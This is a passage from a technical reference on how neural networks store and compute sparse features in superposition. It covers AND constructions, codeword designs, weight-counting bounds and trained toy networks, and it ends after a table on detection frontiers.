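The random layer has normally distributed weights and no biases, so it has no pools. To read the AND of two features, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If only these two features are active and their weights have a standard deviation of 1, the same-sign neurons average 0.80 and the others 0.33. If only one is active, both groups average 0.40 and the averages cancel. Other active features add noise, which averages out over many neurons.

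### Removing errors between layers

A computation with many steps has to prevent small errors from growing. Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each layer of ANDs.

1. The correction layer estimates every feature from the incoming neurons.
2. It gives each feature a new random codeword of about √(n/k) neurons, with weights of +1 or −1, and adds the estimates together on these neurons.
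3. It rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

ReLUs can do the rounding. For example, 3·ReLU(z − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(z − 2/3) is 0 for z up to 1/3 and 1 for z above 2/3, and several such steps make a staircase. If the combined error on every neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes it. The new code still has interference of order √(k/n) because its codewords overlap. Rounding also gives wrong values on the few neurons shared by three or more active features with the same sign.

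About F/√(nk) features share each neuron, so keeping the combined error below 1/3 again limits F to roughly n^(3/2). A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a Boolean circuit with F gates per layer, using about F^(2/3)k² neurons per layer. The network is twice as deep as the circuit and may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so this result is less certain than the one for a single layer.

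The circuit must also stay sparse at every step. A NOT gate applied to a rare feature would be active on nearly every input, so a circuit with many such gates would not be sparse.

### Twelve ANDs on nine neurons

Another way to share neurons is to give each AND its own codeword and send both of its inputs there. In a small example, 24 input features form 12 separate pairs, and nine neurons compute the 12 ANDs. Each active input adds 1 to every neuron in the codeword of its AND. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero when it receives a single active input. The readout for each AND averages the neurons in its codeword.

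In this example, each codeword has two neurons. P is the AND of p and p′, with codeword 12 (neurons 1 and 2). Q is the AND of q and q′, with codeword 14, and R is the AND of r and r′, with codeword 25. If p and p′ are active, neurons 1 and 2 each receive an input of 2 and output 1, so P correctly reads 1.

Suppose that p, q and r are active instead, so all three ANDs are false. Neuron 1 receives inputs from p and q, and neuron 2 from p and r, so both again output 1. P then reads 1, just as it would if it were true, and no threshold on its reading can remove this false positive.

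Three-neuron codewords solve the problem. The affine plane of order 3 gives twelve of them on nine neurons, and any two share at most one neuron. P can have the codeword 123, Q 147 and R 258.

| Active inputs | P with two-neuron codewords | P with three-neuron codewords |
|---|---|---|
| p and p′ | 1 | 1 |
| p and q | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| p, q and r | 1 | 2/3 |

With the longer codewords, neuron 3 receives only p and stays at zero, so P's value is 2/3 instead of 1. A threshold of 5/6 gives the correct answer for all 12 ANDs whenever at most three inputs are active.

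In general, a false AND gets its highest reading when one of its inputs is active together with k − 1 inputs of other ANDs. Each of these adds at most λ to the total over the AND's w neurons, so the reading is at most (k − 1)λ/w. If

(k − 1)λ < w,

every false AND reads less than 1, while every true one reads at least 1. A careful choice of two-neuron codewords would not have helped. Avoiding the false positive requires every codeword to have a neuron of its own, and with two-neuron codewords, nine neurons have room for at most eight of those.

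The network fails with four active inputs. If the fourth belongs to the AND with codeword 369, neuron 3 also outputs 1 and P falsely reads 1. Four-neuron codewords would prevent this, but at most four of them fit on nine neurons by the Johnson bound if no two share more than one neuron. The affine plane of order 4 fits 20 ANDs on 16 neurons.

### A limit from counting weights

In 2024, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit used codewords of this kind to compute any chosen list of ANDs, and proved a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. Shi and colleagues explain that the bound comes from counting how much information the weights must contain.

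1. Choose F′ pairs of features and assign each AND to a numbered output. There are F′! possible orders, and each is a different function.
2. Suppose that one network design must be able to compute any of them, with only the weights changing. The weights then need at least F′! different settings, which takes log₂(F′!) bits, or roughly F′ log₂ F′.
3. A fixed number of n × n weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds only a constant times n² bits. Therefore n must be at least a constant times √(F′ log F′).

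A network of n neurons can compute at most a constant times n²/log n features. Computing a million ANDs requires at least 18.5 million bits of weights, so a network with two n × n weight matrices and eight bits per weight needs at least 1,075 neurons.

Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing with them. For a fixed number of active features, n neurons can store exponentially many features in nearly orthogonal directions. Computing takes more neurons because the weights must also specify which functions of the features to compute.

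The lower bound still holds if each network makes mistakes on nearly half of a test set of F′ inputs, each of which activates the two features of one chosen AND. The test set is restricted to these inputs because most pairs of features are not among the chosen ANDs, so a network that always output 0 would be right on most other inputs. The bound does not apply to any single function, since a particular arrangement of ANDs might have a very short description.

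Adler and Shavit's construction needs a constant times √F′·log F′ neurons when at most two inputs are active, which is within a factor of about √(log F′) of the lower bound. Allowing more active inputs, up to k, increases the width by a factor of order k·2^k·log F.

The construction uses two kinds of codeword. An AND whose inputs have few other uses gets its own codeword, as in the nine-neuron example, except that the codeword is random. An input used in many ANDs gets a single codeword for all of them, and the network reads each AND from the neurons that its two inputs share, as Hänni and colleagues do. If the input instead sent its value to a separate codeword for each AND, it would cover so many neurons that false positives would become common. A further layer writes the results in a new code and rounds them to exactly 0 or 1, so errors do not build up from one set of ANDs to the next.

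### Why the two widths do not conflict

If the list contains every pair of features, F′ is about F²/2, and the counting bound requires more than F neurons. Hänni and colleagues compute every pair with a number of neurons that is only a power of log F. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. The all-pairs layer computes one fixed set of functions, so its weights don't have to encode which list was chosen. Adler and Shavit require a design that can compute any list in any order.

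The all-pairs layer contains half a trillion ANDs for a million features, but the weights into the next layer must still pick out the useful ones and send them to the right places. Suppose both layers have 220,000 neurons and the weights between them are eight-bit. Those weights hold about 3.9 × 10¹¹ bits. By the same counting argument, they can specify an arbitrary ordered list of at most about 12 billion ANDs, or around 2% of those available.

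The limits for deep networks also differ, at about n^(3/2) features for Hänni and colleagues and almost n² for Adler and Shavit. Borobia and colleagues connect the higher limit to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact outputs alone cannot explain the higher limit, because thresholding any estimate with an error below 1/2 also gives the exact answer. Adler and Shavit's network is correct on every input with at most two active features, while the deep network of Hänni and colleagues allows more active features but may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

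### A block construction without errors

Errors disappear if only one computation runs at a time. The post *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network that contains many small circuits, each with L layers of b neurons. Exactly one circuit is active on any input.

The network divides its n main neurons into n/b blocks of b neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, such as (3, 8). When this circuit is active, its input starts in block 3. The weights from block 3 to block 8 are those of the circuit's first layer. A few additional neurons indicate which blocks are in use and give all other blocks a negative bias large enough to make their ReLUs output zero, so block 8 contains the exact result of the first layer. The second layer's weights run from block 8 back to block 3, and the values alternate between the two blocks until the circuit is finished.

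The network contains one circuit for each of the (n/b)² pairs of blocks. It needs n/b + log₂(n/b) additional neurons, rounded up, and two additional layers to load the input and unload the result. A test of an earlier version used 16,384 random circuits of width 8, with 1,024 main neurons and 256 additional ones. The newer version should need only 135 additional neurons. Separate copies of the circuits would need 131,072 neurons per layer.

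The network uses fewer neurons than the separate circuits would, but no fewer weights. Each of the 16,384 circuits has 64 weights per layer, for a total of 1,048,576, exactly the number in a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. Counting parameters suggests that no design of this size could hold many more circuits. For deep circuits of width 8, the post's estimate of the maximum is only about 12.5% higher.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* favors exact constructions because later layers can amplify small errors, and because bounds with unknown constants don't show how large a working network must be. But its method does not extend directly to two or more active circuits. A reader also pointed out a loophole in the comments: the input to each circuit could contain a coded description of that circuit's weights, so a general-purpose network could run any circuit without storing its weights. The author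 agreed that this was a good argument against the setup. A fair count has to include the information in the input code and the readout as well as in the network's weights.

### Existence and training

In all these constructions, a person chooses the codewords and computes the weights from them. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that a trained network would benefit from using them. The proofs also assume features that are exactly 0 or 1, whereas many features of real networks may take intermediate values.

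The result for random layers may narrow this gap, since an untrained layer already contains the AND of every pair and training would only have to find the readouts. The result also weakens a common test of whether a network has computed some feature, in which researchers train a linear readout on the network's activations. Hänni and colleagues note that this test can succeed for an AND that the network never uses.

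The form of the weights is a better clue. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), constructions generally rely on sparse weights, so that each neuron receives little interference from irrelevant inputs. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained has sparse codewords of this kind, and networks trained on Boolean formulas developed shared channels similar to those of Adler and Shavit. Both findings come from examining trained weights, and an existence proof could not have provided this evidence.

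## Trained toy networks that store features

The simplest training experiments leave computation out of the task. A small network receives a list of sparse features, passes it through a layer with fewer neurons than features, and has to reproduce the list. Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2022. The narrow layer holds h = Ax, and the output is

x̂ = ReLU(AᵀAx + b).

To compute the output for feature i, the network therefore takes the inner product of h with the feature's direction aᵢ, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts A and b to reduce the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the basic data, each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1.

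One experiment used 20 features and five neurons, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without the output ReLU, the network always learned only the five most important features. With the ReLU, it did the same when all features were always active. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in pairs with opposite directions. When features were rarest, all 20 shared dimensions.

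### When sharing a dimension pays

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to isolate the choice between storing and dropping a feature. They varied p and the second feature's importance, trained ten networks for each setting and discarded the worst. They also compared the losses of codes that keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions.

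The comparison takes only a few lines. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance I, with I at most 1. A network that drops the second feature and always outputs its mean has a loss of I times the feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). With opposite directions, errors occur only when both features are active. Both outputs are then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is better if

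p < 2I/(1 + 2.5I).

Two equally important features should share a dimension if each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important, the limit is 16%. The loss curves for sharing and not sharing cross at the limit, so the best code changes abruptly there, as the trained networks also did.

Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath, for the same network without a bias, that finds a solution outside the three candidates. When both features are important and often active, the best code can give them nearly the same direction, even though they are independent.

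### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The ReLU also affects which overlaps are harmful. If one feature is active at a time, with value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖aᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)².

The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is interference on inactive ones. Negative overlaps add nothing to the second sum, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. Training therefore does not minimize total squared overlap, the quantity in the frame bounds. Elhage and colleagues compare the task to the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere.

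They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons. Over a wide range of p, the networks stored about two features per dimension, in opposite pairs. At other values of p, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face turned 45 degrees). Each group occupied its own dimensions, orthogonal to those of the other groups, so features in different groups did not interfere.

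Unequal features distort these shapes. When five features shared a plane and each was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature rarer drew its neighbours towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best code dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the best result.

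### Each feature's share of a dimension

The share of a dimension that feature i occupies is

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature orthogonal to all others has a share of 1, and a dropped feature has a share of 0. In an opposite pair of unit vectors, the share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon, each direction has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of −0.81, so the share is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5.

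Elhage and colleagues call this number a feature's dimensionality, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it capacity. The shares cannot add up to more than n, which Scherlis and colleagues prove by an argument close to this one:

1. Row i of the Gram matrix G = AᵀA lists the overlaps of aᵢ with every feature direction. Scale the row to length one and call it uᵢ. The square of its i-th entry is exactly Dᵢ.
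2. G has rank at most n, so all the uᵢ lie in a space V with at most n dimensions.
3. Let eᵢ be the list with a 1 for feature i and zeros elsewhere. The i-th entry of uᵢ is its inner product with eᵢ. Because uᵢ has length one and lies in V, this inner product is no larger than the length of the projection of eᵢ onto V.
4. The squared lengths of the F projections add up to the dimension of V, which is at most n.

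For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Scherlis and colleagues show that Dᵢ is also the squared correlation between a feature's value and its tied linear readout. This fits the earlier result for two features in one dimension, where a linear readout explained half the variance of each. A ReLU readout can do much better, so a share of 1/2 does not mean half the feature is lost.

### How the learned shapes compare with the frame bounds

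The next table compares the groups with the Welch bound for their own number of features and dimensions.

| Group | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Largest absolute overlap | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four are tight frames, so each has the smallest possible total overlap. The first three also meet the Welch bound. A layer made up entirely of pairs, with 60 features in 30 dimensions, also reaches the minimum total overlap, but its coherence is 1, well above the Welch bound of 0.13. Training on this task allows the largest possible overlap between two features because the overlap is negative and the ReLU removes it.

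A layer that mixes groups can fail to reach even the minimum total squared overlap. For example, a triangle and a pair together put five features in three dimensions, with a total of 3.5, slightly above the bound of 3.33. The features' shares still add up to 3. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the shares add up to n if and only if the features split into orthogonal groups that together fill the layer, with each group spread evenly over its own dimensions.

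Random directions do worse on this measure at low loads. For 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, the shares are about 0.34 each and add up to 34. With 1,000 directions they add up to about 48, so a sum close to n is weak evidence of the effect of training when features greatly outnumber neurons.

### The fourth-moment condition for sharing

Scherlis and colleagues worked out when sharing is optimal for a network that is simpler to analyze. Its target is a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and its n neurons square their inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let κ be the average of xᵢ⁴, the fourth moment. With the best bias, the average loss is

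(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖aᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩².

Two equally important features and one neuron are enough to find the threshold. Take v₁ = v₂ = 1. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of κ − 1. If both have squared length m, the loss is 2(κ − 1)(1 − m)² + 4m². The best m is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which gives 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). This is smaller than κ − 1 exactly when

κ > 3.

The same threshold holds for any number of features. At or below it, the best code gives the n most important features a dimension each and drops the others. Above it, features with vᵢ above a cutoff t each get a whole dimension, those with vᵢ below 2t/(κ − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions.

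A normal distribution with variance 1 has a fourth moment κ of 3, so normally distributed features that are always active gain nothing from sharing. Sparsity raises κ because a rare feature needs large values to reach a variance of 1. If a feature's active values are uniformly distributed around zero, κ is 1.8/p, where p is the probability that the feature is active, so κ exceeds 3 when p is below 60%. At p = 1%, κ is 180, and the most important feature that shares can be almost 90 times as important as the least important one.

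Networks with ReLU neurons and with GELU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU, showed a similar pattern, with an abrupt change for common features and a gradual one for rare features. But the quadratic network put all its sharing features in one large group instead of many small ones. With small groups, rotating the layer can make each neuron mix only a few features. No rotation does this for a large group, so the network's task affects how hard its neurons are to interpret.

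### Correlated features

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always appeared together, unlike the independent features described so far. If there was room, these features got orthogonal directions. In a network with ten neurons and two such sets of ten features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between features from different sets. When there was less room, features that appeared together got neighbouring directions or merged into one. Features that never appeared together got opposite directions.

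Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as "the". Each input records which of these words occur in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network can use the many correlations between words. If "December" appears, "Christmas" is more likely, so an overlap between their directions moves the estimate for "Christmas" the right way on average.

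The frame bounds don't account for this benefit of correlated features. The best linear readout misses only the variance outside the n directions of feature space in which the data vary most. That missed variance is σ²(F − n) when the features are uncorrelated, and it can be much less when they are correlated. In the trained network, the twelve months lay in a circle in calendar order, and a linear readout explained 98% of their variance even though no two months were orthogonal.

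The effect can be large, as the word "Beatles" shows. The network hardly reproduced "Beatles" when given that word alone, but in real passages its output explained more than half of the word's variance. The other words improved the estimate in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU prevented most false alarms in similar passages without the word.

Narrow layers and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favour this kind of code. To store F features, a code that keeps each one at full strength and relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs a total squared weight of about F, whereas a linear projection onto n dimensions needs only n. With 200 neurons, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 neurons and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a smaller test with twelve features whose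 correlations followed a circle, the directions also formed a circle in layers of up to five neurons, but formed opposite pairs in layers of six to ten.

Features can form a circle without correlated inputs, as they do in networks trained to add numbers on a clock face. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the sines and cosines that the networks compute with. Their explanation based on correlations is more convincing for the months, because the correlations in the text match the learned circle.

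### Polysemantic neurons with neurons to spare

A neuron can also respond to several features when the network has at least as many neurons as features. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of Lecomte and colleagues (2024), random starting weights can lead two features to the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) also cites Lecomte and colleagues as evidence that starting weights alone can make neurons polysemantic.

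If each of F features settles on one of n neurons at random, about F(F − 1)/(2n) pairs of features will share a neuron by accident. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even though at least 900 neurons are unused. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not show that the network ran out of neurons. Comparing n with the number of features that can be read back is a better test.

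### Why random codes also come close to the bound

Borobia and colleagues show that random codes nearly reach the lower bound on interference, so coming close to that bound is weak evidence that a code was carefully optimized.

They measure interference with the best linear readout for each feature, on the condition that it reports the feature at full strength. The result depends on the feature's leverage hᵢ, which is the squared length of the projection in step 4 of the proof above. The smallest possible sum of squared interference on feature i is 1/hᵢ − 1. Adding this up over all features and dividing by the lower bound F(F − n)/n gives the ratio

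R = n(Σ 1/hᵢ − F) / (F(F − n)).

If the directions span the whole layer, the leverages add up to n. R is then 1 exactly when every feature has the same leverage, n/F, and any unevenness raises it. But with twice as many features as neurons, a typical variation of 10% in leverage raises R by only about 2%. Random directions have nearly equal leverages because they are all drawn in the same way.

| Code | R |
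|---|---|
| Random codes in seven sizes, with 4.5 to 85 features per dimension | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Random code, 100 features in 50 neurons | 1.0187 |
| Trained network of the same size | 1.0006 |
| 40 published matrices from language model research | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| Sparse autoencoders for a language model with random weights | 1.0038–1.0065 |

The trained network, which had to compute with its features as well as store them, has an R of 1.0006, which is closer to the bound than the random code's. But the random code was already within 2% of the bound, so the trained network's value means little without that comparison. R is exactly 1 even for the useless code that puts pairs of features on the same neuron.

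The comparison with random directions depends on the readout. With the tied readout of the toy networks, 100 random directions in 50 dimensions have about twice the minimum interference, so a trained layer of opposite pairs has less interference than chance would give. At 85 features per dimension, the interference of random directions is within about 1% of the minimum, even with a tied readout.

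Of the 40 published matrices, 24 come from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. The other 16 are weight matrices from a language model. All 40 had a higher R than a random code of the same size. It also took 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the random code to make at least one feature impossible to detect with a threshold on a linear score.

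Training an autoencoder does not by itself seem to cause this excess. In one published pair, the same procedure produced autoencoders for the language model SmolLM2-135M and for a copy with random weights. R was higher for the trained model in all ten layers, at 1.0105 or more. In this pair, at least, the difference must come from what the model had learned. Correlated features that cluster, as in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, would make leverage uneven, but Borobia and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their measurement also counts directions that an autoencoder never uses, and it does not show that a lower R would make an autoencoder more useful.

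### What a known target makes possible

Researchers choose the features in these toy networks, whereas in a language model they have to guess them, so they can inspect each feature's direction and change one cause at a time. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that sparse features and a ReLU at the output are enough for ordinary training to produce superposition. The evidence that the particular shapes occur in other networks is much weaker, since the shapes changed with the loss and with the correlations between features. Elhage and colleagues call the geometry in some ways "too elegant to be true" and suspect that part of it is peculiar to their model.

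The target also makes decoding unusually easy, because every feature has its own output and ReLU. A language model has no such output layer, so the number of features a toy network can store is a poor guide to the number a language model can use.

These storage networks also cannot be used to test whether codewords are regular. In the networks of Elhage, Scherlis, Prieto and their colleagues, rotating all the feature directions together leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not favour directions that use only a few neurons. Testing the predictions from group testing and design theory requires a network that applies a ReLU to the shared neurons themselves.

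## Trained toy networks that give each feature a sparse binary code

In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The naive solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than the naive solution and treated all features alike, so it seemed to compute in superposition, with features sharing neurons.

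### The mixing term in the first network

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower error to a side effect of the architecture. Braun's network places the 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection adds this embedded input to the layer's output, and the network reads the sum back along the same directions. Random directions overlap a little, here by about 0.03, so each feature comes back with a small mixture of the others, which the layer has to correct. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a plain layer on the target

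ReLU(x) + Cx,

where the mixing matrix C contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

They divided the squared error by the probability that a feature is active. On this scale, ignoring a feature gives a loss of 1/6, the average of ReLU(x)² for x between −1 and 1, and the naive solution has half that loss, 0.083. Braun's network reached a loss of about 0.06. Without the mixing term, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer did better than 0.083. A network trained with mixing also returned to the naive loss as soon as training continued on data without mixing. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased, up to about 0.03.

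It may seem odd that noise in the target makes the task easier, but a short calculation (this reference's own) shows how it can. When one feature is active and positive, the target multiplies the input by I + C. Without mixing, all 100 directions of feature space count equally, and 50 neurons can reproduce only 50 of them. A symmetric C stretches about half of the directions and shrinks the others, so the layer can reproduce the stretched ones and lose less on the rest. If the entries of C are random with standard deviation σ and the layer outputs zero on negative inputs, the lowest possible loss is about

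(0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²)/6.

The minimum loss is 0.063, at a noise level of σ = 0.028, and both values are close to those in the experiments. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly in the subspace of the 50 most stretched directions, as this explanation requires. A network they built from C alone beat the naive loss but not the trained network's, so part of the trained solution remains unexplained.

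### Why the loss has to punish large errors

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the task but removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x). The neurons have no biases, and each output is a plain weighted sum of the neurons. Each feature is active with probability 0.02, so two are active on average, and active features take random values between −1 and 1.

With squared error, training still found the naive solution. With the fourth power of the error, the network learned all 100 features about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times as high. Other exponents above 2 had the same effect. To measure how unevenly the error was spread over the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, but 0.999 for an exponent of 2.

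Inputs with one active feature are enough to explain why 2 is the dividing line. This calculation is also this reference's own.

1. Without biases, doubling a positive input doubles every output. Feature j with value t therefore produces t times a fixed list of outputs. Let these lists be the columns of a matrix M, which should ideally be the identity.
2. Everything passes through 50 neurons, so M has rank at most 50, and the squared entries of M − I add up to at least F − n = 50, or 1/2 per feature. The naive solution reaches this minimum exactly, because half of its features have no error and half have an error of 1. No other solution can beat it under squared error.
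3. A shared code can only tie. Suppose that each feature comes out at s times its true value and leaks equally into the other 99 outputs. By the Welch bound, each leak is at least s/√99, so the squared errors add up to at least (1 − s)² + s². At s = 1/2 this equals 1/2.
4. A higher exponent leaves the naive solution's errors unchanged, since they are 0 or 1. The errors of the shared code are fractions, and their higher powers are smaller.

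With the fourth power, the total (1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99 is smallest at s = 0.82. When a single feature is active and positive, the trained network's output for it is about 0.81 times the correct value, with almost no variation between features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise attribute the shortfall to weaker outputs leaking less into the many inactive features.

At the best s, the shared code's total is about 90 times smaller than the naive solution's 1/2. The measured factor of 28 is lower, probably because most inputs that contain any active feature contain several. The calculation also predicts that the shared code has a higher ordinary squared error than the naive solution when features are active 1% of the time, 0.00118 per output compared with 0.00083. Borobia and colleagues retrained both kinds of network at that sparsity and measured 0.00119 and 0.00083.

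The storage networks of Elhage and colleagues did share dimensions between features under squared error, but each of their outputs had a bias and a ReLU, which can remove small leaks. Here the outputs are linear and the leaks remain, so sharing is worthwhile only if the loss gives small errors very little weight.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The trained input weights form two separate groups, around 0.34 and −0.02, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.01. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, which make up its codeword, and each neuron has large weights from 10 to 12 features.

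Chance would not produce such even numbers. Placing the same number of large weights at random would give a standard deviation of about 2.2 for the codeword lengths and about 3.1 for the loads. In the trained network, neither standard deviation can be above 1, because the lengths all lie within a range of two, and so do the loads. The features all have the same frequency and importance, and the theory predicts regular codes in that case.

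To check that the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another feature with an equally long codeword. In every case, the decoder's largest output was then the one for the second feature. So the choice of active neurons, rather than their exact activations, determines which output is largest.

The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996), the matrix that best undoes them in the least-squares sense. Replacing the trained decoder with the pseudoinverse raises the loss by 15%, mostly because the input weights had adapted to the trained decoder. A network that used the pseudoinverse throughout training had a loss only 5% higher than the original's.

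Once the codewords are known, three numbers are almost enough to describe the network: the weight on the codeword, the weight off it and the scale of the decoder. A network rebuilt this way has 1.13 times the trained loss, compared with about 56 times for a random network. Adjusting every input weight separately reduces the ratio to 1.05. Neurons that serve more features have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation in the weights. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron serves the same number of features, so differences in that number cannot fully explain the variation.

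### The separate effects of equal loads and small overlaps

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also replaced the trained codewords with designed ones and fitted the same three numbers. This experiment is a more direct test of the regularity prediction than the trained weights are, because it changes one property of the code at a time.

All the designed codes in the next table have five neurons per feature. To reduce overlaps, the researchers tried 800,000 exchanges per code, each swapping one neuron between two features' codewords, and kept those that did not increase the sum of squared overlaps. An exchange does not change the number of neurons in any codeword or the load on any neuron, so the rows show the effect of equal loads and the columns show the effect of smaller overlaps. Losses are relative to the trained network's.

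| Loads on the neurons | Overlaps left to chance | Overlaps reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 | 1.36 |
| Equal | 1.67 | 1.12 |

Reducing overlaps and equalizing loads both lower the loss, but reducing overlaps has the larger effect. It lowers the loss by 28% when loads are random and by 33% when they are equal. Equalizing loads lowers the loss by 12% when overlaps are random and by 18% when they are reduced.

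Equal loads help partly because they make small overlaps possible. A neuron can serve at most 12 features if no two of them share another neuron. With random loads, some neurons serve as many as 17, so some of their features must share a second neuron. Exchanges that keep the loads fixed cannot repair this.

Every designed code had codewords of equal length, so the experiment did not test whether equal length matters, although the theoretical case for this property is the strongest. The three-number version of the trained code has slightly unequal lengths, yet its loss of 1.13 is about the same as that of the best designed code, so differences of one or two neurons in length seem to matter little.

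The result also makes it less likely that training found an especially good set of codewords, because a random procedure that equalizes loads and reduces overlaps does equally well. The rest of the trained network's advantage comes from its exact weights and decoder.

### Length and overlap against the predictions

If no two features may share more than one neuron, 100 features on 50 neurons can have codewords of at most five neurons. The Bloom filter formula gives about 17 neurons per feature when two features are active. But negative inputs activate almost no neurons, so on average only one feature turns on its codeword, and the formula then gives about 35. The trained networks averaged 5.5 neurons per feature, which is close to the design limit and far from both Bloom filter values. Among the designed codes, those with five neurons per feature had the lowest loss.

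This may be because the Bloom formula minimizes false alarms for the all-on decoder, whereas the trained network has to output values through weighted sums. The network's error therefore depends on how much features leak into one another. Two random codewords of w neurons share w²/n neurons on average, which is 0.5 for w = 5, so overlaps of 0 and 1 are equally far from the average. With a suitable negative weight on neurons outside the codeword, these two overlaps produce leaks of equal size and opposite sign. For a given total of squared leaks, equal sizes minimize the fourth-power loss.

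The next table gives the cosines between feature directions, calculated for this reference from the trained network's average weights (0.34 and −0.02) and codewords of five neurons. For comparison, the Welch bound is 0.10.

| Neurons shared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.35 |

A code in which no pair shares more than one neuron would therefore be fairly close to the bound. The first two cosines would be equal in size if the weights on neurons outside the codeword were about −0.04, twice the trained value. The trained weights are probably closer to zero because a negative weight makes a neuron respond when the feature is negative, and the correct output is then zero.

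Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not report how many neurons each pair of trained codewords shares, but their averages imply that the trained code is not a perfect design. The 50 neurons form 1,225 pairs, and if no two features shared more than one neuron, each pair could occur in only one codeword. A codeword of five neurons contains 10 pairs, one of six contains 15 and one of seven contains 21. The reported averages imply at least 545 large weights across the 100 codewords. Since at least one codeword has seven neurons, the codewords contain at least 1,226 pairs in total. At least two features therefore share two or more neurons, and their cosine is well above the Welch bound.

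At these lengths, about 500 of the 4,950 pairs of features would share two or more neurons by chance. The trained code probably has far fewer, because its three-number version performs like the designed codes with reduced overlaps (1.13 against 1.12) and much better than the code with equal loads and chance overlaps (1.67). This is good indirect evidence for the overlap prediction, but counting the trained code's overlaps would settle it.

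### How many active features the trained codes can handle

Borobia and colleagues measured how well linear scores can detect the features in retrained versions of these networks. For each code, they calculated the frontier, the number of active features below which a threshold on a linear score can detect every feature without error. The calculation assumes values of 0 or 1, although the networks trained on values between −1 and 1.

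They also measured leverage, which averages 0.5 here.

| Code with 100 features and 50 neurons | Leverage of individual features | Average frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fourth power | 0.48 to 0.52 | 4.49 |
| Trained on squared error | 0.01 to 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Random directions | 0.39 to 0.63 | 3.16 |

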